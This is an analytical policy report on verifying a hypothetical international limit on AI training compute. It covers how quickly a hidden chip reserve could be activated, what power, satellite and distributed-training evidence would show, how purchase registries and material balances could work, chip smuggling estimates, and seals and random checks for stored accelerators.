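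For a hall that already has power and cooling, the 19 days at Colossus are the best evidence, although xAI may have started training on only part of the system. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* is the source for the "matter of weeks". The six-hour figure comes from Dell (2026), which commissioned the test behind it. At six hours per rack, 20 crews working round the clock could start 1,000 racks in about 13 days, not counting the time needed to join them into one cluster. Two to three weeks is therefore plausible for an experienced operator who has everything ready. A government that had never done it would probably take longer, especially if the racks had spent years in crates and needed new coin cells or thermal paste.

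### What a verifier can see once the racks are running

Wasil and colleagues make the case for watching energy and data centres. They want warnings that are early, meaning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable. A state could measure the electricity that reaches a site, either with devices on the grid or with grid data that its spies obtain, and convert it into an estimate of the calculations done there:

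operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

Economists have done something similar with China, comparing electricity use with reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated.

In 30 days at 130 MW, the example reserve would use about 94 gigawatt-hours, which is easy to measure. The second term is harder to estimate because it depends on which chips are inside. An analyst who assumed that the hall contained older A100s would underestimate the amount of computing by a factor of about 2.7. Wasil and colleagues admit that such measurements are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

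Outsiders can already estimate the size of a known site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and chip data to estimate that one Google data centre has 237 MW of computing load and 199,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more computing than the example reserve has, but it uses nearly twice the power. Applying Omaha's ratio of computing to power to a 130 MW hall full of GB200 racks would give about 109,000 H100-equivalents instead of 180,000. A verifier would therefore know that a large site was running, but only roughly how much computing it had.

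A site's heat shows when it starts up. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes satellites that detect chillers and substations warming up, often days or weeks before the operator announces anything. The company sells these images, so its account is partly advertising, but the physics is sound. According to DataCentreNews UK, the images have a resolution of 3.5 metres, day or night, and a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. With passes that frequent, the delay would come from analysts and governments rather than satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such imagery as one of several methods for future AI agreements.

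### Is there time to respond?

How much warning a verifier needs depends on what the reserve can finish in the meantime. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, a GB200 accelerator has half its 8-bit rating, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of the rated speed, 30 days of running gives:

72,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would double the total. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, the largest known training run as of October 2025, so the reserve would need about 80 days to match it. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, would take just over three days.

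The verifier has to notice the activity, confirm what it is, and persuade governments to act. Nobody has tested how long this takes. Suppose it takes 14 days to notice the activity, 7 to get inspectors inside, and 30 to agree on a response and carry it out, 51 days in all. The table compares those 51 days with the time the owner needs for 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that small sites and replacement racks could also be ready in 19 days.

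| How the owner starts the reserve | Days before training | Days of training | Likely first sign | Days between first sign and end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builds a site as fast as xAI did | 122 | 30 | Construction | about 150 |
| Uses one hall standing ready | 19 | 30 | Deliveries, then heat | 30 to 49 |
| Uses 22 small sites standing ready | 19 | 55 | Possibly higher power use | 55 to 74, if anyone notices |
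| Replaces older machines | 19 | 30 | Possibly lorries | 30 to 49, if anyone notices |

The verifier has a comfortable margin only if the owner still has to build a hall. If one hall is ready, the verifier would be at least two days late, or about three weeks late if the first sign is heat after all the racks are running.

The result depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. A run as large as Grok 4's would give the verifier 50 more days at a single site, enough to respond under these assumptions. But Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year. If so, reaching the same ability as the 80-day run would take only eight days a year later.

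Late detection still has some value. A party that expects discovery may decide not to violate the agreement, and inspectors can still shut the hall down afterwards. But by then the owner has a trained model and can copy it to other machines, so for a ban on building a particular kind of model, a warning is useful only if it comes before training ends.

### Scher and Thiergart's case for small sites

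In 2024, Scher and Thiergart replied to the power argument by pointing out that a reserve doesn't have to run in one place. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. They cite an estimate that about 500 existing data centres have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a violator might not need new buildings. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites of 5,000, and they argue that a state intent on breaking a treaty could easily afford to pay 30% more for it, a figure they use as an illustration.

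Split into 6 MW portions, the example reserve would fill about 22 sites with 45 racks each. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, and with newer chips each site would now have roughly 8,200 H100-equivalents instead of 5,000. Epoch AI allows about 196 kW per rack, including cooling and other equipment, so a site would draw nearly 9 MW. This is still below the 10 MW at which the satellite classifier described earlier became reliable.

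Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find it difficult to conceal a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they don't rule it out. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that many data centres under 100 MW are less likely to be reported and could add up to a significant amount of computing. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it.

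Liquid cooling weakens the reply a little. Scher and Thiergart expected that some powerful chips would work with air cooling, and that a state could disguise any differences in cooling equipment. But NVL72 racks need liquid cooling and far more power per rack than most older halls can supply. Many of the 500 data centres would need new pipes and power cables before they could take 45 such racks. That work would require contractors, cause delays and let more people know about the reserve.

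Utilities could also notice the new load. Six megawatts is about the most that one local American distribution line carries, so adding that much requires the utility's help. But an existing data centre already has its connection, and if the state ordered the violation, the utility may be acting on the state's orders too.

As with warehouses, splitting the reserve makes random inspections more effective. If its 22 sites were all among 500 large data centres, 63 random visits would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 22. Inspectors would have to make those visits within about ten weeks and be able to recognise undeclared racks among declared ones.

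### Distributed training since 2024

How visible a reserve becomes depends on whether chips at separate sites can train one model. *Agora* (2026) explains why chips have usually been kept together. Accelerators in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one building exchange tens, but even there communication can delay training if engineers are careless. Links between ordinary sites are slower still. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) contrasts over 400 gigabits a second inside data centres with less than 10 between scattered machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the practice of training at one large, easily detectable site made computing attractive for governments to regulate, and that newer methods could end that practice.

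In the simplest way of splitting a run, every site keeps a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. Normally the sites combine their results after every step. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site take many steps alone before the sites compare copies:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_old is the set of model weights all sites started from, and θ_m is site m's weights after its own steps. The average change, Δ, then guides one update to the shared model. If the sites take 100 steps between exchanges, they send about a hundredth of the data they would send by exchanging after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that taking up to 500 steps between exchanges reduces quality only a little.

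The loss grows with the number of sites. Training across eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. The same curve gives a factor of about 1.8 for 22 sites, so the example reserve would need 55 days to do what it could do in 30 at one site, as the table above shows. This penalty is much larger than Scher and Thiergart's 30%, and it gives the verifier 25 more days than a single site would.

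Newer methods may shrink the penalty. *SPICE* (2026), from November, has each machine exchange fewer of the model's numbers with more partners, and reports that this limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows and tolerates temporary slowdowns in the links. Dedicated fibre might avoid the penalty, because the sites could combine results after every step as usual. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW run across 23 sites linked by 4,800 km of fibre. It would take at most 5% longer than a run in one place, and the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But laying thousands of kilometres of new cable is slow and visible, so this design helps a company short of power more than a state trying to conceal a training run.

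Companies have also moved towards spreading training across sites, for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts of power are easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. It now sells network equipment for this purpose, which it says raises throughput across sites 1.9-fold.

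Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) has the most relevant result for a verifier. It describes a training method in which groups of chips don't wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are working, as long as a minimum number report, and the rest catch up later. In experiments with thousands of chips, the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average, conventional training spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for training in 16 groups. The method was designed to handle broken hardware, but the central program would treat a site closed by inspectors in much the same way. Shutting one of 22 sites might therefore slow a run by about 5% instead of stopping it.

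No one has publicly trained a model across many loosely connected sites at the scale of the example reserve. By the end of 2025, the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest conventional runs, although they had been growing 20-fold a year. Other work is smaller still. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that matched centrally trained ones, the smallest on 16 separate GPUs. These projects struggle with slow links and small budgets, but a state could rent good fibre and put more than 3,000 identical accelerators at each site. Scher and Thiergart called their reading of the field cursory, but work since has mostly supported their forecast. A run over 22 sites now looks like a difficult engineering project rather than a research problem.

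Some uses of a reserve need little or no fast communication between sites. Each site could run its own copies of an existing model, for example as AI agents. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, is also easy to split between sites. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, collected such answers from more than 800 separate machines for its INTELLECT-2 model.

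### Limiting spare power as well as chips

Because a ready hall saves the owner so much time, an agreement could limit spare powered capacity too, meaning data-centre space that has electricity and cooling but no chips using them. Data centres are also easier to find than crates of chips. If a party may keep only 20 MW of spare capacity, it can start about 150 of the 1,000 racks immediately. The other 850 have to wait for new construction, which gives the verifier at least the four months that xAI needed and probably much longer.

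Such a limit would complement a limit on chips, because the purchase of a reserve may not appear in records, but a shortage of power would still delay its use. Nadella's complaint that Microsoft might have chips it couldn't plug in suggests that even a very rich company can face this delay.

The limit would be hard to apply while the industry is growing fast. SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, or about 137 MW a day, so one day's growth could house the whole example reserve. As with a limit on chips, a violator could also use any allowance made for ordinary deliveries.

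A production freeze makes empty halls easier to notice, but it also creates more of them, because failed chips can't be replaced. If a party runs 2 GW of chips and loses 10% of them in a year, it frees 200 MW, which is more than the reserve's racks need. The permitted power would therefore have to fall as the old chips failed. A party might also switch off ordinary servers to make room. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share is probably lower now, and many of those halls would need refitting for liquid-cooled racks, but inspectors would miss them if the rules covered only empty space.

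Replacing older machines defeats the limit completely. A declared 130 MW site full of H100s has about 108,000 of them. If the owner replaces them with the example reserve, the site's computing power rises by two-thirds, to 180,000 H100-equivalents, while its electricity use and heat stay about the same. An older hall may need new cooling pipes first, but one with liquid cooling needs little visible work. The violator gains only the difference, 72,000 H100-equivalents, as long as the H100s stay switched off, but they can be stored in the empty crates as the next reserve. A meter at the gate would show nothing unusual, so the verifier would need someone inside the hall to check the rack labels against a list.

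## Why do purchase records carry most of the weight, and how much can they show?

An inspector who checks rack labels against a list needs a list that the owner did not write alone. The companies that make, package and sell accelerators could provide one if they recorded every serial number. But no public registry covers the millions of chips already sold, and a state that makes its own chips can influence every entry about those chips.

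### Why start at the factory?

The argument for verifying at acquisition has three premises: stored accelerators are very hard to find, every advanced accelerator passes through a few factories and vendors before anyone can store it, and those companies will record each one honestly. If all three are true, a verifier's best chance to register an accelerator is when it is made and sold.

The warehouse calculations support the claim that stored chips are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in chip production. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced wafers.

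Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking every new chip from factory to installation would be technically sufficient today. Inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking also works for small quantities, whereas a hidden cluster gets harder to find as it shrinks. A registry entry for a single chip is as useful as an entry for one chip among 10,000. They compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and six include production tracking.

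Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate. Some large data centres run classified government networks, and inspectors admitted to them would mostly be checking for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart would locate all chips at an initial date and monitor them from then on, while still monitoring data centre construction. They warn that far more capable AI might find ways to make advanced chips outside the present supply chain.

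Honest recording is the least certain premise, because several companies write the records and some of them could gain from a false entry.

### One accelerator from wafer to first location

A Blackwell accelerator begins as two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Epoch AI assumes, in the notes to its chip component data, that TSMC finishes the wafer containing them about ten weeks before Nvidia sells the accelerator. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four weeks. A packaging plant then mounts the dies beside eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight weeks. A server maker such as Dell builds the finished accelerator into a rack, and the buyer chooses where the rack goes first.

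| Stage | Record | Who could falsify it? | What could a verifier compare it with? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic wafer | Foundry's production and shipping records | The foundry, or a customer using a false name | Dies received by the packaging plant |
| Memory | Memory maker's sales records | The memory maker or a distributor | Stacks received by the packaging plant |
| Packaging | Counts of working and failed packages | The packaging plant | Dies and memory stacks used |
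| Server assembly | Server serial numbers matched to accelerators | The server maker | Accelerators shipped by the designer |
| Sale | Invoice and customs declaration | The reseller or buyer | The other party's invoice or customs record |
| First location | Delivery and installation records | The buyer or data-centre operator | A visit to the site |

The example reserve contains 144,000 logic dies and 576,000 memory stacks. TSMC is Taiwanese and most of the memory makers are Korean, so a false count of accelerators would have to match the records of companies in several countries. Together, these records are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

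Inspectors can track accelerators better by counting advanced packages or high-bandwidth memory stacks than by counting logic wafers, because most of those packages and stacks go into accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading American accelerator designers used about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. They used only about 10% of TSMC's most advanced logic wafers, and most of the rest went into products such as phones.

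A registry should begin with production, because sales records alone would miss chips that the maker has not yet sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. The H200 has the same 8-bit rating as the H100, so that stock was nearly four times the example reserve. It is also easy to underestimate from company accounts, which value inventory at manufacturing cost. Epoch AI puts that cost at $3,480 per H200, or about $2.45 billion for the whole stock, far less than the chips would sell for.

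Inspectors would also have to count the failed packages and see them destroyed. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages work when made with the more mature form of TSMC's packaging, and that fewer work with the newer form, which Blackwell uses. It expects Nvidia to sell about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. At that volume, an error of 1.2 percentage points in the reported share of failed packages would be about 71,000 accelerators, nearly the whole example reserve.

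### The material balance

A material balance brings these records together:

remainder = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed − declared holdings

For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out. If every figure is correct, the remainder is the number of chips that somebody holds but has not declared. If the figures are estimates, the remainder also contains their errors. When the errors are independent, its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is:

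σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The remainder is therefore at least as uncertain as the least certain figure in the balance, however small the remainder itself may be.

Suppose a verifier can estimate a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents with a standard error of 1%, or 150,000, which is much better than anyone can do today. The example reserve of 180,000 is then only 1.2 standard errors from zero. If the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can treat the remainder as suspicious only above about 247,000. A real reserve of 180,000 would produce a remainder that large only about a third of the time. To detect the reserve 95% of the time, the verifier would need a standard error of 0.36% or less. With a stock of 50 million, the likely total at the end of 2026, it would need 0.11%.

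Real estimates fall far short of this standard. In Epoch AI's sales data, the top of each interval is roughly twice the bottom, which corresponds to a standard error of 20–25% on each figure. These errors partly cancel when many figures are added, but bookkeeping mistakes remain. According to its changelog, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the holdings of "other" owners. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is 5% of the world total and more than five times the example reserve.

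Koopmanschap and Barten use the same ownership data for a rough public tally of untraced chips. Of the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a named company, apparently measured in H100-equivalents, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of them and leave about a million untraced, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too optimistic for stored chips, because a company can appear in the data as the owner of a million accelerators and still keep 72,000 of them in an undeclared warehouse.

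A balance works better for a party with fewer chips. If a country holds 2 million H100-equivalents and its records are accurate to 1%, the standard error is 20,000, and the example reserve is nine times that size. At 10% accuracy, the reserve is again too small to distinguish from error. A verifier should therefore make separate balances for each country, and preferably for each large buyer, as well as one for the world.

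### What serial numbers change

With serial numbers, a verifier can compare manufacturers' sales records with a party's declaration instead of subtracting one large estimate from another, so the size of the world's stock no longer matters. If manufacturers report selling 72,000 accelerators to a party and none of the chips' serial numbers appears in its declaration, the verifier can ask about each one.

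Such a registry would still contain mistakes. Nvidia's sales for 2025 and 2026 come to roughly 10 million accelerators, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 10,000 false discrepancies. But clerical errors should be scattered over many buyers and dates, whereas 1,000 missing racks would probably come from a few orders. The owner can also resolve an innocent error by showing the inspector the chip.

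The best public example of such a comparison concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators can look into the gap of about 50,000, but it does not prove that the chips went somewhere illegal, because crated chips in an uncatalogued warehouse would leave the same gap. Epoch AI's model of chip smuggling allows for the possibility that none of them went anywhere illegal.

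A registry fails when entries are false or absent. Policy analyst Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House of Representatives committee cites a press investigation that found smugglers had falsified server serial numbers before inspections. Inspectors can catch duplicates by comparing serial numbers across sites, and an identity built into the chip is harder to copy than a label. An absent entry is more serious, because comparing two lists won't reveal a chip missing from both. Only an independent count, such as the number of memory stacks delivered to the packaging plant, would reveal the gap. The material balance is therefore still useful as a check on the registry, though it is too coarse to replace it.

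### Chips sold before any registry

A registry that starts today records only new chips. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, then after one year the registry would cover 60% of all chips ever sold, after two years 84%, and after three 94%. But if an agreement freezes production on the day the registry opens, there will be no new chips to record. Verifiers would then have to rely entirely on records that companies had already kept for their own purposes, such as invoices and warranty files, and on what each party chose to declare.

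Smuggling despite export controls gives some idea of how many chips those records could miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The range runs from 1.6 to nearly nine times the example reserve. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

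Epoch AI combined two estimates. One multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles. The other starts with alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. The larger is an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers. A Supermicro executive charged in it has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name the company or its other executives, according to Fortune (2026).

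The undetected share is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters found about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000, and 10% would imply 2.8 million. An earlier estimate from the think tank CNAS (2025) was even less certain, putting the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

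Most of these chips are probably running, since the buyers paid high prices for them. The estimates measure how many accelerators can go missing from the legal record, and provide little information about how many are in storage. They also come from a period without a registry, so they don't predict how well one would work. They do show how large the problem would be on an agreement's first day. The 90% interval for smuggled chips in China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is at least seven times the size of the example reserve.

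Public records show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found purchases of 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also identified 50 diverted shipments in three years of trade data. They were worth about $13.4 million, which is roughly half a percent of the value in the largest prosecution. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

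Comparing both sides' records of a transaction can reveal more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from another Asian country in 2024–25, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $3.7 million a rack, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 860 racks. Trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country classifies goods, but a verifier can use a discrepancy this large to decide which companies' records to request.

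A baseline declaration would probably reduce the gap, though it could also discourage honesty. A Chinese company that declared smuggled accelerators might expose its foreign suppliers to prosecution. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove part of that risk, but governments that had spent years enforcing export controls might find it hard to accept.

### Dies and memory count too

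A party can also hold the parts of accelerators, as Huawei did on a large scale. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies for its Ascend accelerators, in violation of US export controls, and that China acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A registry of finished accelerators would not have listed any of these parts.

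The number of dies Huawei obtained from TSMC is disputed. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that Huawei bought more than two million through shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* covers a think-tank report with a similar figure. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the difference between 2 million and 2.9 million dies amounts to up to 450,000 accelerators. TSMC presumably had accurate records of the wafers it made, but it didn't know which company would eventually use them. The US government later introduced a rule requiring chip foundries to check their customers more carefully.

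A verifier can convert a stock of parts into the number of accelerators it could become:

potential accelerators = the smaller of (dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator) × packaging yield

Each 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks. If 80% of packages work, 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks could become about 1.2 million accelerators. An agreement that counted only finished accelerators would not have counted any of these parts.

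Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's production includes a material balance for the memory. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that 80% of packages work. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used some of the memory in about 300,000 of its older 910B accelerators, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each.

Memory obtained: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB

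Memory used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Accelerators the rest could supply: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000

A 910C has roughly three-quarters of an H100's rated computing power, so the remaining memory could have supplied somewhat more than the example reserve. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remaining memory would be enough for 150,000 accelerators, and if it received 90%, there would be enough for 410,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026, so Huawei has probably built much of it into finished accelerators by now.

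Counting high-bandwidth memory would still not be enough, because about half of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 probably use another kind of memory, which is slower but easier to obtain. Inspectors would also need to count dies and know which packaging plants can join them to memory.

### Buying ahead of a limit

The memory purchases also show that buyers stock up when they see a limit coming. The United States announced its controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that month alone, according to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses. News of the plan had leaked in August by one account and nearly six months ahead by another. Chinese chip makers also stocked up on manufacturing equipment, ordering years' worth from Japanese and Dutch suppliers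 before those countries matched American restrictions.

Treaty talks would probably give buyers much more than a month's notice. If recent growth has continued, chip makers now sell the equivalent of the example reserve every two or three days. A wealthy party could legally build such a reserve during the negotiations, with complete records.

Negotiators could reduce the incentive to buy early by choosing a reference date before the talks became public and counting everything bought after it against each party's limit. This would work only if sellers had kept good records since that date, which is a reason to require record-keeping well before anyone agrees on a limit. A record-keeping requirement does not stop anyone from buying, so it gives buyers less reason to hurry than a ban would. Some would still see it as a warning and order early, but their orders would be in the registry.

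### The cost to lawful buyers

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building a limited verification system before the political will for a strong one exists. The early system would have gaps, but its legal powers and precedents would let governments close them quickly. Baker draws this lesson from nuclear agreements, where the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. However, companies would bear the costs immediately, even though a treaty might never be agreed.

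The clerical work of registering all 5.9 million accelerators that Nvidia is likely to sell in 2026 would cost about $300 million, assuming $50 per accelerator. That is roughly 0.1% of their price at $40,000 each. Delays, legal risk and the loss of commercial secrecy would probably matter more to buyers. A registry would show how fast each AI company was expanding, which its competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know.

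Export controls already place duties on many companies besides chip makers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns freight forwarders, banks and data-centre operators that they too may face enforcement. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stricter checks by resellers and distributors, and for chip producers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists it among the smuggling cases, so a single check at installation is evidently not enough.

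The burden depends heavily on the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small firms as well as the largest AI companies. One NVL72 rack holds 11 times the limit. A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents would spare most small buyers, but a party could then divide the example reserve into 180 lots below the limit. Registering chips at the factory avoids both problems, because the manufacturer records every accelerator, whatever the size of the order, and only large holders need to accept inspections.

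### States that make their own chips

Records are least reliable when one government has power over everyone who writes them. Nvidia's production figures can be compared with those of a Taiwanese foundry and Korean memory makers. Huawei, however, can design an accelerator, have the foundry SMIC make the dies, get memory from CXMT and sell to a domestic buyer, all within China. The Chinese government could keep some accelerators out of the record by ordering all four to report the same false total.

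China could create the example reserve in one year by leaving a fifth of Huawei's expected 2026 output undeclared. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators that year to provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. A foreign verifier without access to the factories would have trouble noticing the missing chips, because outside estimates of Chinese production rest on uncertain figures for memory supply and factory losses.

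Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track and restricting exports of chip-making equipment. This approach could work on a country that needs foreign machines and has few in stock. It is much harder to impose on China, which already has factories and has bought equipment in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out political obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

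Other countries still have some leverage over China. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Legal access to foreign accelerators or memory could therefore be very valuable to China, and an agreement could offer that access if China let inspectors into its foundries and packaging plants. The offer will lose value as Chinese production improves. China would presumably demand equal access to American records, and might be reluctant to rely on Taiwanese companies to confirm them.

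## How can declared chips in storage be kept accounted for?

Inspectors can keep track of declared chips in storage with seals, cameras, random checks and a list of serial numbers. In a store the size of the example reserve, about 300 checks would be enough to notice if 1% of the chips were missing. But these methods cannot reveal undeclared chips that a party keeps in other buildings. Location software adds little because it works only when the chips have power.

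### Confining chips to declared sites

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification sketches in detail how states could keep AI chips accounted for. Baker offers the sketch as evidence that methods states have already accepted could work, not as a policy recommendation. In it, each state gives an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of its advanced AI chips, and keeps this information up to date. Chips good enough for data centres are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage facilities and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between these places for a limited time.

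Under such a rule, crated chips in an undeclared warehouse are a violation whatever the owner's motive for keeping them.

Scher and Thiergart's version also registers owners, and a buyer has to update the entry after a sale. They think such a registry could be ready in less than a year. They also suggest moving chips into a few facilities, though companies would still own them. This should be easier for stored chips than for running ones, because a warehouse needs little power. However, a building that held several reserves would attract thieves, and an enemy might bomb it in a war.

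| Event | What the owner does | What inspectors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | Registers serial numbers and location | Compare them with the maker's records, open a sample of crates, seal all of them |
| Storage | Leaves the seals alone | Check seals and camera footage, open random crates at short notice |
| Testing or repair | Gives notice before breaking a seal | Count the contents again and fit a new seal |
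| Transfer | Gives notice of date and destination | Check seals at both ends |
| Installation | Reports the data hall | Read the serial numbers there |
| Destruction | Holds the chips until inspectors arrive | Read the serial numbers and watch |

A tamper-evident seal carries a unique mark and should show visible damage if anyone opens it, though it doesn't keep anyone out. An inspector who has counted the 72 accelerators in a rack and sealed the crate can later confirm that count by checking one seal instead of 72 serial numbers. The whole example reserve therefore needs only 1,000 seals. By Baker's figures, nuclear inspectors verify about 25,000 seals a year.

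Cameras work better in a store than in a data centre, where technicians replace parts all the time. Most days nothing in a store should move, so software can pick out the few minutes of video in which something does. If a camera fails, inspectors can check the seals to see whether anyone opened a crate in the meantime.

An operator asked to produce certain chips could always claim that they had just been transferred to another site. Baker therefore suggests that every site keep arriving chips for a minimum period before sending them on. Baker also suggests cameras and GPS devices for the journey. A GPS device for each lorry would cost very little compared with a load worth about $37 million.

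Destruction has to be witnessed because an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep them. Baker also considers a compulsory waiting period, after which the chips would be obsolete and it would matter less whether the owner destroyed them. That works only while production is growing. Under a freeze, old chips keep their value, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction and make sure that no usable memory stacks survive.

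### How many chips do inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If a share m of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of checks needed:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − m)

If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting this, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so they need 299 checks. Baker multiplies the result of the same formula by the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the exercise. The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice, which makes the answer slightly too high.

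| Share missing | Accelerators missing from the example reserve | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7,200 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 3,600 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 720 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 72 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the store, so sampling works well for very large holdings. If parties declared all of the roughly 10 million accelerators that Nvidia has sold in 2025 and 2026, and 72,000 later disappeared, 415 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Baker considers a much harder case, in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs only 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection. Baker estimates that this is less than ten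 times the work nuclear inspectors do now, relative to the size of the world economy.

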